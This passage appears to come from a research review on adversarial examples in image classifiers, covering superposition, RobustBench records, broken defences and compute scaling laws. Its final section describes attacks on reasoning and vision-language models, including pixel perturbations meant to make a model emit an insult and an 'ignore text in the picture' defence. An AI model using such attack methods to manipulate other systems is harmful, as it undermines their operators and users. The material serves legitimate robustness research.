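On photographs, superposition explains much less unless experimenters force the network to use few dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that process a picture as a sequence of patches, and narrowed the layer before the final scores. For each successful attack on a CIFAR-10 network, they compared its side effects on the other eight classes with those predicted from the overlap between class directions. With two units for the ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but the narrow layer reduced accuracy on unaltered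 images to 58.7%. With ten units, that accuracy was 89.3% and attacks still succeeded, but the correlation fell to 0.16. A strong penalty on large weights raised the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer, because it led the network to use only a few dimensions. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) explore the possibility that superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and reconstruct them. When features appeared more rarely, the networks stored more features per unit and became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a comparison of two such networks, features overlapped about half as much in the robust one.

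In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to change superposition in them directly. They used versions of ResNet18, a common image classifier, that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet at different radii. To estimate superposition, they trained a sparse autoencoder on each version, a second network that tries to rebuild the first one's internal activity from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis interpret as less superposition. They could think of no other reason for the smaller errors, but robust networks may vary their activity along fewer directions, which would make it easier to rebuild regardless of how much the features overlap.

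Stevinson and colleagues also explain the relabelled pictures differently. They think an attack acts on useful features that happen to overlap inside the network, so a new network can learn something useful from the result. Ilyas and colleagues treat a fragile pattern as a property of the photographs, whereas Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. Deciding between these views would require training a superposition-free network on photographs and testing whether it is still easy to fool. Experiments on the small artificial tasks can't settle this, because those tasks contain no faint patterns that predict the label.

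In *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, Ren, Du and colleagues (2026) attribute adversarial vulnerability to the usual practice of training all layers together. They instead train one layer at a time, so that pictures of the same class end up close together. Their main tests use random noise and a single-step attack on MNIST and greyscale CIFAR-10, but a single-step attack is too weak to establish robustness.

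As a description of how attacks work inside a network, superposition is compatible with the hardness account, and a network can be fragile for either reason or both. On a provably hard task, the rule that reads the label off the extra coordinate is still fragile, even though it uses a single feature and so has no overlapping features. Conversely, adversarial training quickly made Gorton and Lewis's small networks more robust, so the fragility of those networks was not a sign of an intractable search.

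The stronger claim, that superposition is the main reason networks are easy to fool, does compete with the hardness explanation. Gorton and Lewis point out that superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one, so a robust network would have to give up some of that capacity. A wide enough network could then regain the lost capacity and be both robust and accurate, whereas extra width would not help anyone find a secret key. Rice and colleagues found that wider networks eventually reached higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but even the widest ones lost much of that accuracy when training continued.

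## What adversarial training has achieved on standard benchmarks

Robust accuracy on new pictures has risen a great deal since Mądry and colleagues introduced adversarial training. In late 2020, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* listed their method at 44.04% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, at a radius of 8/255. The table shows the record since then at the same radius. Its later figures come from the model tables in *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues.

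| Published | Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs added | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| October 2020 | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2023 | Pictures from a better image generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | The same with a modified network design | 93.27% | 71.07% |
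| 2024 | More generated pictures, larger training run | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The share of test pictures that an attacker can get misclassified has fallen from 56% to 26%. It fell 22 percentage points by October 2020 and another 8 in the four years after that.

The 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues still held the CIFAR-10 record in a May 2026 copy of the tables. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Progress may have stalled, or researchers may have stopped submitting models.

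On CIFAR-100, the best network dates from 2023 and has a robust accuracy of 42.66% at radius 8/255, compared with 28.42% for the best entry from 2019. On ImageNet, where the radius is only half as large (4/255), the best figure is 59.68%, from a method first posted in December 2023. The best ImageNet entry from 2019 reached 29.22%.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered pictures. Bunzel found that they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 points less accurate on CIFAR-100 than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The measured distances between CIFAR-10 classes don't make this loss of accuracy unavoidable.

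### Where the gains came from

Nobody designed the leaderboard as an experiment, but it contains pairs of CIFAR-10 networks that differ mainly in one respect.

| What changed | Robust accuracy before | Robust accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Extra photographs | 57.14% | 65.87% |
| A newer image generator | 66.10% | 70.69% |
| About seven times as many weights | 67.31% | 70.69% |
| Weight averaging | 61.56% | 62.54% |
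| A different loss function | 67.31% | 67.73% |
| A modified network design | 70.69% | 71.07% |

These comparisons are rough. Those for extra photographs, network size and weight averaging each use two networks from the same research group, but the others use networks from different groups, which may have changed other settings too. Still, more and better training pictures account for far more of the progress than new loss functions or network designs do. Extra photographs also raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, from 30.03% to 36.88%.

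Weight averaging requires little extra computation. The trainer keeps a second copy of the weights and, after each step, moves it a small fraction of the way towards the current ones. Bartoldson and colleagues used a fraction of 0.5%, so the copy is roughly an average over the last 200 steps, and random fluctuations from single batches mostly cancel out.

Without extra training images, the original method has improved little. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 48.18% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for plain adversarial training, using the network design that RobustBench listed at 44.04%. It also tests a recent add-on to adversarial training, which raised robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 51.58% to 52.70% but slightly lowered it under AutoAttack, to 48.10%.

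Larger networks help, but network size did not limit the 2023 record of 70.69% robust accuracy. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million on more images and reached 71.59%. This doesn't refute the conjecture of Li and colleagues that much higher robust accuracy would require much larger networks, but it does show that, for that amount of computation, training on more images helped more than the extra weights did.

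### Training on generated pictures

The generators behind the recent records are mostly diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then turn pure noise into a new picture over several steps. If the model is given a class to draw, that class becomes the picture's label. The trainer generates millions of pictures in advance, mixes them with the originals and attacks each batch as usual. Bartoldson and colleagues used one original for every seven generated pictures and ten attack steps per batch, so each training step took nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They trained their best network on 500 million pictures, counting repeats.

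A steady supply of new pictures makes it harder for the network to memorize its training set, which is what happens in robust overfitting. But the new pictures have to resemble photographs. The usual measure of this is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An existing network converts each picture into a list of features, and the FID compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these features for real pictures ($r$) and generated ones ($g$):

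$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big).$$

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) between generated and real pictures is 0 if the means and covariances of their features are the same. One generator that Bartoldson and colleagues tested had an FID of 35.54 when it drew each picture in 5 steps and 1.82 when it took 20. As the pictures improved, networks reached a lower loss with the same amount of training computation. This is probably because a network trained on distorted pictures becomes robust around those pictures, and even an unlimited number of them would not correct the mismatch with real photographs.

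One of their networks was trained only on generated pictures and reached a robust accuracy of 71.7% on real test pictures. In 2020, the best network on RobustBench trained without extra pictures reached 57.14%. If the generator was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training pictures, then part of the low accuracy that seemed to come from having too few photographs actually came from inadequate methods and too little computation.

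### Proven robustness and unfamiliar changes

Certified robust accuracy has also improved, but it remains much lower than accuracy under attack, which can overstate robustness. The best certified result that Prach and Lampert cite for CIFAR-10 is 78.1% at a Euclidean radius of 0.14. The best network on RobustBench reaches 84.97% under attack at a radius of 0.5, even though that radius is more than three times as large.

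Some of the difference may come from damaging changes that attacks miss. Some certainly comes from the proofs, because keeping a network simple enough to analyse lowers its accuracy. The steady gains that Prach and Lampert measured in certified results confirm that more data helps, because no weakness in an attack can explain them.

Adversarial training has helped less consistently with kinds of change that were absent from training. Croce and colleagues tested several CIFAR-10 networks on 1,000 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained ones scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training can still improve average accuracy across many kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur. On that measure, a large network trained against attacks in the maximum norm scored 82.82%, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary network,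 but methods designed for corruptions reached 92.78%. On ImageNet, one adversarially trained network scored 36.09% on corrupted pictures, slightly below an ordinary network's 39.48%.

These corruptions are not chosen to fool a particular network, so they are an easier test than an attack of similar strength. A network that misclassifies foggy images has evidently not learned to see as people do, even if it resists small pixel changes. A rising score at 8/255 is therefore progress on one kind of robustness, and researchers can achieve it without getting much closer to the human classifier whose existence motivates the hardness account.

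### Defences that did not hold up

Many published defences have much lower robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard than in their original papers. In 2020, the leaderboard listed four defences with clean accuracy of about 89% to 94% and robust accuracy between 0% and 1.35%. Two of them had appeared at major conferences.

Some reported accuracies are plainly impossible. Carlini's *yet another broken defense* describes a paper that reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST at a radius of 0.5 in the maximum norm. At that radius, an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can exceed about 10% accuracy.

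A paper accepted at a leading security conference claimed that another defence, Sabre, reduced the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) points out that the paper reported higher accuracy with an attack than without one and never tested an adaptive attack, meaning one designed specifically for Sabre.

Adaptive attacks matter because AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model. A recent example is MeanSparse, which researchers add to a trained network to suppress small variations in its internal activity. Under AutoAttack, networks with MeanSparse set records on all four benchmarks Bunzel examined. But RobustBench lists the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each model, and its figures for these networks are lower than AutoAttack's.

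| Benchmark | MeanSparse under AutoAttack | MeanSparse as listed | Same network design without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.12% | 58.92% | 59.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean radius 0.5 | 87.28% | 84.33% | 84.97% |

Presumably somebody found an attack that works around the added step. In all four cases the network loses its advantage and does slightly worse than one of the same design without MeanSparse.

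Re-evaluations of defenses can also contain errors. In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed an ensemble that processes an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from different layers of the network. They reported robust accuracy close to the best previous result on CIFAR-10 and above the best on CIFAR-100. Other researchers designed an attack against the ensemble and measured far lower accuracy. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* then found that the attack's code had let some changes to the images exceed the permitted radius. With the limit enforced, the ensemble kept some of its robustness. The first re-evaluation therefore overstated how badly the defense failed, though the accuracy originally reported is still poor evidence of a breakthrough.

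### From many attempts to hardness

Croce and colleagues count more than 3,000 papers on adversarial robustness. The lack of a solution after so much work is weaker evidence of computational hardness than it is for factoring large numbers, where cryptography relies on a similar argument. Anyone can check a claimed factorisation by multiplying the factors, but checking a defence takes skilled work, and finding the right attack may take years. In 2020, researchers circumvented thirteen recent defences from leading conferences, and no single strategy worked against all of them.

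The broken defences no longer count as counterexamples to the hardness account, which a working defence with very high robust accuracy would have refuted for practical purposes. But many of them only made it harder for an attacker to follow the gradient and left the network's decisions as fragile as before. These were hardly serious attempts to find a robust classifier, so their failure is little evidence of how hard it is to find one.

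Most of the defences that survived are variations on adversarial training, so they are not independent attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that robust classifiers are feasible to find and that each independent approach has a 1% chance of finding one. The probability that every approach fails is then 37% for a hundred approaches and 82% for twenty, so a hundred failures would be some evidence of hardness, but twenty would be very little. Thousands of papers may contain only a few dozen different ideas. RobustBench narrows the range further by excluding defences that use randomness or run an optimization for each image, since these often obstruct gradient-based attacks without making the classifier more robust.

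We can't tell from the size of the remaining gap whether computational hardness causes it. Under attack, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network still fails on 19% of the test set, not counting attacked pictures that no longer show their original class. Computational hardness, too few training pictures and immature methods could each explain those errors.

On the provably hard tasks, neither extra data nor a better training method lifts an efficient learner's robust accuracy above guessing. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, researchers have raised robust accuracy from 44% to almost 74%, mainly by adding images, generating better ones and training for longer. We would expect this improvement if data and methods had been the limiting factors. It rules out the simplest version of the hardness account, in which classifying photographs robustly is hard in the same way as those tasks.

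Computational hardness could still apply to only some images. For example, three quarters of images might be robustly classifiable from patterns that an efficient learner can find, while the rest require a secret key. With ten classes, a learner without the key would eventually classify all of the first group correctly and a tenth of the second by guessing, for a robust accuracy of 77.5%. Until it approached that level, more data and better methods would keep improving its accuracy, just as they would on a task with no hard part.

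## How robust accuracy grows with compute and data

More training pictures, more realistic pictures and longer training have all raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's performance from its size, its data and the computation used in training. If the formula holds far beyond those runs, we can use it to estimate how large a network, and how much data and computation, current methods would need to reach human-level robustness. Robust classifiers could be hard to find in the sense that they require a lot of these resources.

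### A formula for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight networks, with 6 million to 316 million weights, on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. They used seven generator settings, with FIDs from 1.65 to 35.54, and the networks saw almost every picture only once. To the results they fitted the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\epsilon},$$

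where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ the number of training pictures and $L$ the loss on the attacked test set. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of pictures grows. The third is a floor that neither of them lowers. For network size, the fit gave $\alpha = 0.24$ and $A = 6.69$. For the number of pictures it gave $\beta = 0.23$ and $B = 9.89$, and for the floor $E = 0.48$. The two exponents for the realism of the pictures are $\zeta = -0.28$ and $\epsilon = 0.16$. Less realistic pictures therefore raise the floor, and they also leave less to gain from adding more of them.

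Bartoldson and colleagues fitted five of the constants to 40 runs with the best generator, and $\zeta$ and $\epsilon$ to runs with three other settings. The formula then accurately predicted the losses for two settings they had left out of the fit. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images, which had an FID of 35.54.

Robust accuracy was calculated from the loss $L$ with the linear formula accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 $L$. The attack was 40-step PGD, which gives robust accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack does.

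Their best network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images. For a network of that size and an FID of 1.65, the formula gives a robust accuracy of 73.7%. We can also calculate how many percentage points each term in the formula subtracts from 100%.

| Part of the formula | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|
| Limited network size | 4.4 |
| Limited number of pictures | 5.6 |
| Generated pictures that are not fully realistic | 6.1 |
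| Floor that remains with perfect pictures | 10.2 |

The split is approximate, because the realism of the images also affects the second row. But it suggests that small networks and scarce data each explain part of the shortfall, and that neither explains most of it. The table has no separate row for computational hardness, which could contribute to any of these losses. The constants describe how much network size and data this one training method needs, and a better algorithm might need far less.

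The computation for a run, counted in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations), is

$$C \approx 7{,}822 \times N \times D.$$

The factor is usually 6 for ordinary training of language models. It is much larger here mainly because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the picture, about 145 on average here, and because each training step takes as much compute as 27 forward passes. The ten attack steps take 20 of these, a pass on the unaltered picture takes one, and computing the loss and its gradient takes six. With two operations per use of a weight, this gives 2 × 145 × 27, or about 7,800. The largest run used in the fit, with 316 million weights and 100 million pictures, took $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. The best network took about $1.4 \times 10^{21}$.

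### Extrapolating to 10³⁰ FLOPs

For a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives the best balance between network size and number of pictures. Both should grow at about the same rate, roughly as the square root of the computation. The part of the loss above the floor then shrinks as

$$C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx C^{-0.117}.$$

Ten times the computation removes only about 24% of this excess, and halving the excess takes about 370 times the computation. The next table gives the formula's results with the best balance at each level of computation.

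| Training compute (FLOPs) | Robust accuracy, best existing generator (FID 1.65) | Robust accuracy, perfect pictures (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| $10^{23}$ | 77.6% | 82.8% |
| $10^{25}$ | 80.2% | 85.7% |
| $10^{30}$ | 82.8% | 88.7% |
| unlimited | 83.7% | 89.8% |

The ceiling near 90% applies only to perfect pictures, which no generator produces. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that, with perfect pictures, reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of 2024. This amount of computation is about 700 million times what their best network used.

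The published constants are rounded, but they put the accuracy at $10^{30}$ FLOPs slightly below the human estimate of 90.46%, and the curve's ceiling is below it too. So $10^{30}$ FLOPs is roughly where the curve has almost stopped rising. Because the curve is so flat there, lowering the target accuracy by three points would reduce the compute needed by a factor of a hundred thousand.

The formula was fitted to runs spanning about three orders of magnitude, from roughly $2 \times 10^{17}$ to $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs, and the estimate lies almost ten orders of magnitude beyond them. The estimate is for a network with nearly 3 trillion weights, trained on about 45 trillion images. The formula predicted the record network's accuracy to within about a point, but that run was only six times as large as the largest run in the fit.

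Bartoldson and colleagues also tried two other formulas. In the simplest, the lowest loss at each level of computation follows a plain power law with no floor. For pictures with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at $10^{25}$ FLOPs, while the two formulas with a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63. By the same straight line, these losses correspond to robust accuracies of about 88%, 80% and 79%. The plain power law's prediction is below the floors of the other two formulas, which are 0.56 and 0.55. The training runs alone don't show whether robust accuracy has a ceiling. The two formulas with a floor also give different ceilings, and the more elaborate one puts it at about 87% for perfect pictures.

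All the runs used the same family of convolutional networks, the same dataset and perturbation radius, and the TRADES loss with ten attack steps. The estimate of $10^{30}$ FLOPs for human-level robustness assumes that nobody improves on this recipe. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that meaningful progress requires more efficient algorithms and better architectures.

### Fewer pictures and a flatter curve

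A smaller study from the previous year found an even flatter curve. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the network's size, the loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training, and they trained some of the networks with a million generated pictures. They then divided the range of computation into 19 bins, took the best network in each, and fitted

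$$\text{accuracy} = 50.86 \times (\text{FLOPs})^{0.01}.$$

With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which raises 60% to about 61.4%. Reaching 90% would take more than $10^{17}$ times the computation of their best network. This estimate is very sensitive to rounding, since any exponent between 0.005 and 0.015 rounds to 0.01, and across that range the factor varies from about $10^{35}$ down to $10^{12}$. The fit is also loose, with an $R^2$ of 0.76, and a power law for accuracy must fail eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

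Another reason not to read the curve as a limit is that all of it is lower than what other researchers had already achieved. Debenedetti and colleagues' best robust accuracy was 60.14%, but an earlier paper had reported 63.58%. When they rebuilt that paper's training recipe as closely as they could, they got 59.92%, and they never found the cause of the gap.

They also found that networks trained with generated pictures gained much more from extra computation than networks trained without them. Bartoldson and colleagues had far more generated pictures, and better ones. For a network of 266 million weights that sees 20 million fresh pictures, the size and approximate training length of the rebuilt recipe, their formula gives about 66% under AutoAttack. That is six points higher for about the same computation. More than half of the difference could be due to the failed reproduction, and the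 rest presumably to the pictures. On the flatter curve, gaining six points would take on the order of 10,000 times as much computation, so a curve fitted to one recipe can badly overstate the computation needed for progress.

### What curve the hardness account predicts

On the provably hard tasks, robust accuracy would stay at chance until there was enough compute to find the secret by brute force. The curves for CIFAR-10 look very different. But photographs might contain many small secrets instead of a single large one, which could make the curve smooth.

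Suppose every picture depends on one pattern, and that finding a pattern means trying all the values of a secret key. A key of $k$ bits takes about $2^k$ tries. Suppose also that long keys are rare, so that the share of pictures whose key has more than $k$ bits is $2^{-0.117k}$. A learner that can afford $C$ tries finds all the keys of up to $\log_2 C$ bits, and the share of pictures it still gets wrong is

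$$2^{-0.117 \log_2 C} = C^{-0.117}.$$

This has the same exponent as the law fitted to CIFAR-10, although every pattern in the example requires an exponential search. The same shape also appears in ordinary language-model training, where nobody suspects a secret key, and Bartoldson and colleagues took the basic form of their formula from work in that area. A power law at one image size is therefore compatible with both the hardness account and its rivals.

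Taken literally, the fitted law describes an efficient algorithm. Learning theory usually counts a learner as efficient if its running time is polynomial in the size of the input and in 1 divided by the permitted excess error. Under the fitted law, reducing the excess loss to $\delta$ takes computation proportional to about $(1/\delta)^{8.5}$. This is polynomial, so the curve gives no sign of exponential growth, but the method would still need far too much computation to be useful.

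The floor could also be a sign of hardness. If some pictures required a key too long for anyone to find, robust accuracy would level off below human accuracy. With perfect pictures, the predicted ceiling is close to the rough estimate of human accuracy, which suggests that there are few pictures that people can classify but models could not at any scale. However, the two formulas with a floor give ceilings three percentage points apart, and the human estimate is no more precise than that, so several per cent of the test pictures could still be of this kind.

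A better test would fix a target for robust accuracy and measure how the compute needed to reach it grows as the task becomes harder, for example with larger images, more classes or a wider radius. Exponential growth under every known method would favour the hardness account. A new method that reached the same accuracy with the same images and a small fraction of the compute would count against it, especially if the advantage grew with scale. None of the scaling studies described here measures how compute grows with task difficulty on images, but a few measurements come close to that or to such a comparison between methods.

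### Larger pictures and a billion photographs

Adversarial training on ImageNet has also improved with scale. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) increased the largest adversarially trained networks from about 200 million weights to a billion, and the training set from about a million photographs to more than a billion. Because most photographs on the web have a caption instead of a class label, the network learned to match each attacked photograph with its caption, which a separate language network had turned into a list of numbers. Robust accuracy at a radius of 4/255 reached 71.0% under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record.

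Most of the gain seems to have come from the data and the training schedule rather than the last increase in network size. In results that Wang and colleagues published with their code, the next smaller network reached a robust accuracy of 69.8% after the same training. The billion photographs also contain information that the original ImageNet set lacks, so the jump is consistent with the view that robust training had been short of data. The jump doesn't show how much a better search could have extracted from the original million photographs.

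To make training at this scale practical, Wang and colleagues started with small pictures and weak attacks, and used full-size pictures and stronger attacks only for a short final stage. They compared several starting sizes using a smaller network and the original ImageNet photographs. Every network finished on 224 × 224 pixel pictures.

| Picture size in the first stage | Relative compute | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
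|---|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 | 1.0 | 75.5% | 54.5% |
| 160 × 160 | 0.5 | 74.7% | 53.9% |
| 112 × 112 | 0.25 | 73.0% | 52.5% |
| 96 × 96 | 0.18 | 70.0% | 49.9% |

This is the closest these studies come to measuring how compute grows with picture size. Going from 112 × 112 to 224 × 224 pixels quadrupled the compute used in the first stage and raised robust accuracy by two points. Nothing here suggests that compute grows explosively with picture size, but it had to rise in proportion to the number of pixels because each network processed the same number of pictures. Wang and colleagues did not measure how much compute each size needs to reach the same accuracy. The small drop in accuracy at 112 × 112 mainly shows that a network can learn most of what it needs from coarse pictures.

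The schedule is also a modest example of a way to reduce computation. It gave up two points of robust accuracy for a quarter of the first-stage computation. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, from 2023, reports that minor changes to the network also had a significant effect on robustness, above all replacing the layer that cuts the picture into patches with a few convolutional layers. One of the modified designs was the most robust in the maximum norm across several ranges of network size and computation. These gains show that earlier recipes wasted computation, but they are too small to show that human-level robustness is achievable with a practical amount of it.

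### Natural changes instead of the worst change

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) appears to offer a much broader scaling law. It compares 36 image models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. Ten times as much data lowered the share of successful attacks by 3.2 percentage points on average, and ten times as many weights lowered it by 13.4 points.

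These attacks differ from the ones the hardness account is about. Zimmerli and colleagues added random perturbations, drew geometric masks over the pictures, inserted other objects, and used existing collections of corrupted pictures and artistic renditions. They didn't limit the size of a change or use the networks' gradients. The 36 models were standard, without adversarial training. (In a separate experiment, three networks fine-tuned on masked pictures coped with new mask shapes but not with new colours.) Ordinary networks have a robust accuracy near zero against an attack that follows the gradient, so a better score on masks and corruptions is weak evidence of robustness to the worst change within a given radius.

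The effect of data is also hard to isolate because models with more training data tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59), so the 3.2 points probably include some of the benefit of size. How the data was selected mattered a great deal. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, had an attack success rate of 10.3%, and models trained on about 155 times as much data were almost as robust.

### The cost of defending text classifiers

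For language models that classify text, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured how much adversarial training it takes to bring the success rate of attacks below 10%. It reanalysed public data from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) and found that the computation needed grew as $N^{0.60}$, where $N$ is the number of weights in the model. The 95% interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78. A model ten times as large thus needed about four times as much computation for adversarial training, while the computation for its original training grew faster.

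Each training step takes compute roughly in proportion to the model's size. If total compute grows only as $N^{0.60}$, a model ten times larger must need about 40% as many steps. Larger models apparently learned to resist these attacks from fewer examples.

The result is encouraging for anyone who trains large models, but $N$ is the size of the model, not the difficulty of the task. The hardness account concerns how the required computation grows as the problem gets harder, and these classifiers differed in size but were given the same problems. The training recipe also varied with model size, and a defence that meets the target against one attack may not meet it against a stronger one. Canale notes that in the original study, attackers gained more from additional computation than adversarial training did.

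### More computation for each picture

The studies discussed so far used their computation for training. If robust classifiers exist but none runs efficiently, the computation should go into classifying each picture instead. Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer, so users can give them more computation per question by letting them write more.

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025) tested the effect of longer reasoning on two OpenAI reasoning models, without any adversarial training for the tasks. In many cases, though with important exceptions, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang et al., 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller open models. But when attackers had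 access to the intermediate reasoning steps, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

Images were one of the exceptions. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zaremba and colleagues tested a reasoning model on pictures altered to fool a different system. The attacks succeeded 46% of the time, and still 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

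McDonald and colleagues propose that extra reasoning helps only if training has already prepared the model for the kind of picture it faces. They tested this on three related models that answer questions about images and had received different amounts of adversarial training. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 and tried to make the model produce a particular insult, which was also written in the picture. The defence was an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss after 300 steps, with a higher loss meaning a more robust model.

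| Adversarial training | Attacker's loss without the instruction | Attacker's loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | attack succeeded |
| Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction helped only the model with extensive adversarial training. Similarly, a larger model gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues made the part that processes images more robust. Longer reasoning apparently can't correct a model's mistakes in processing an image.

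This is mild evidence against the idea that image classifiers lack robustness because robust classification is too slow to run. If speed were the main obstacle, more computation per picture should have helped even without robust training. The evidence is mild because these experiments used the extra computation for written reasoning, which may be a poor way to examine pixels. A slow robust classifier, like the one that tries every seed of a pseudorandom generator, might have to use computation quite differently.
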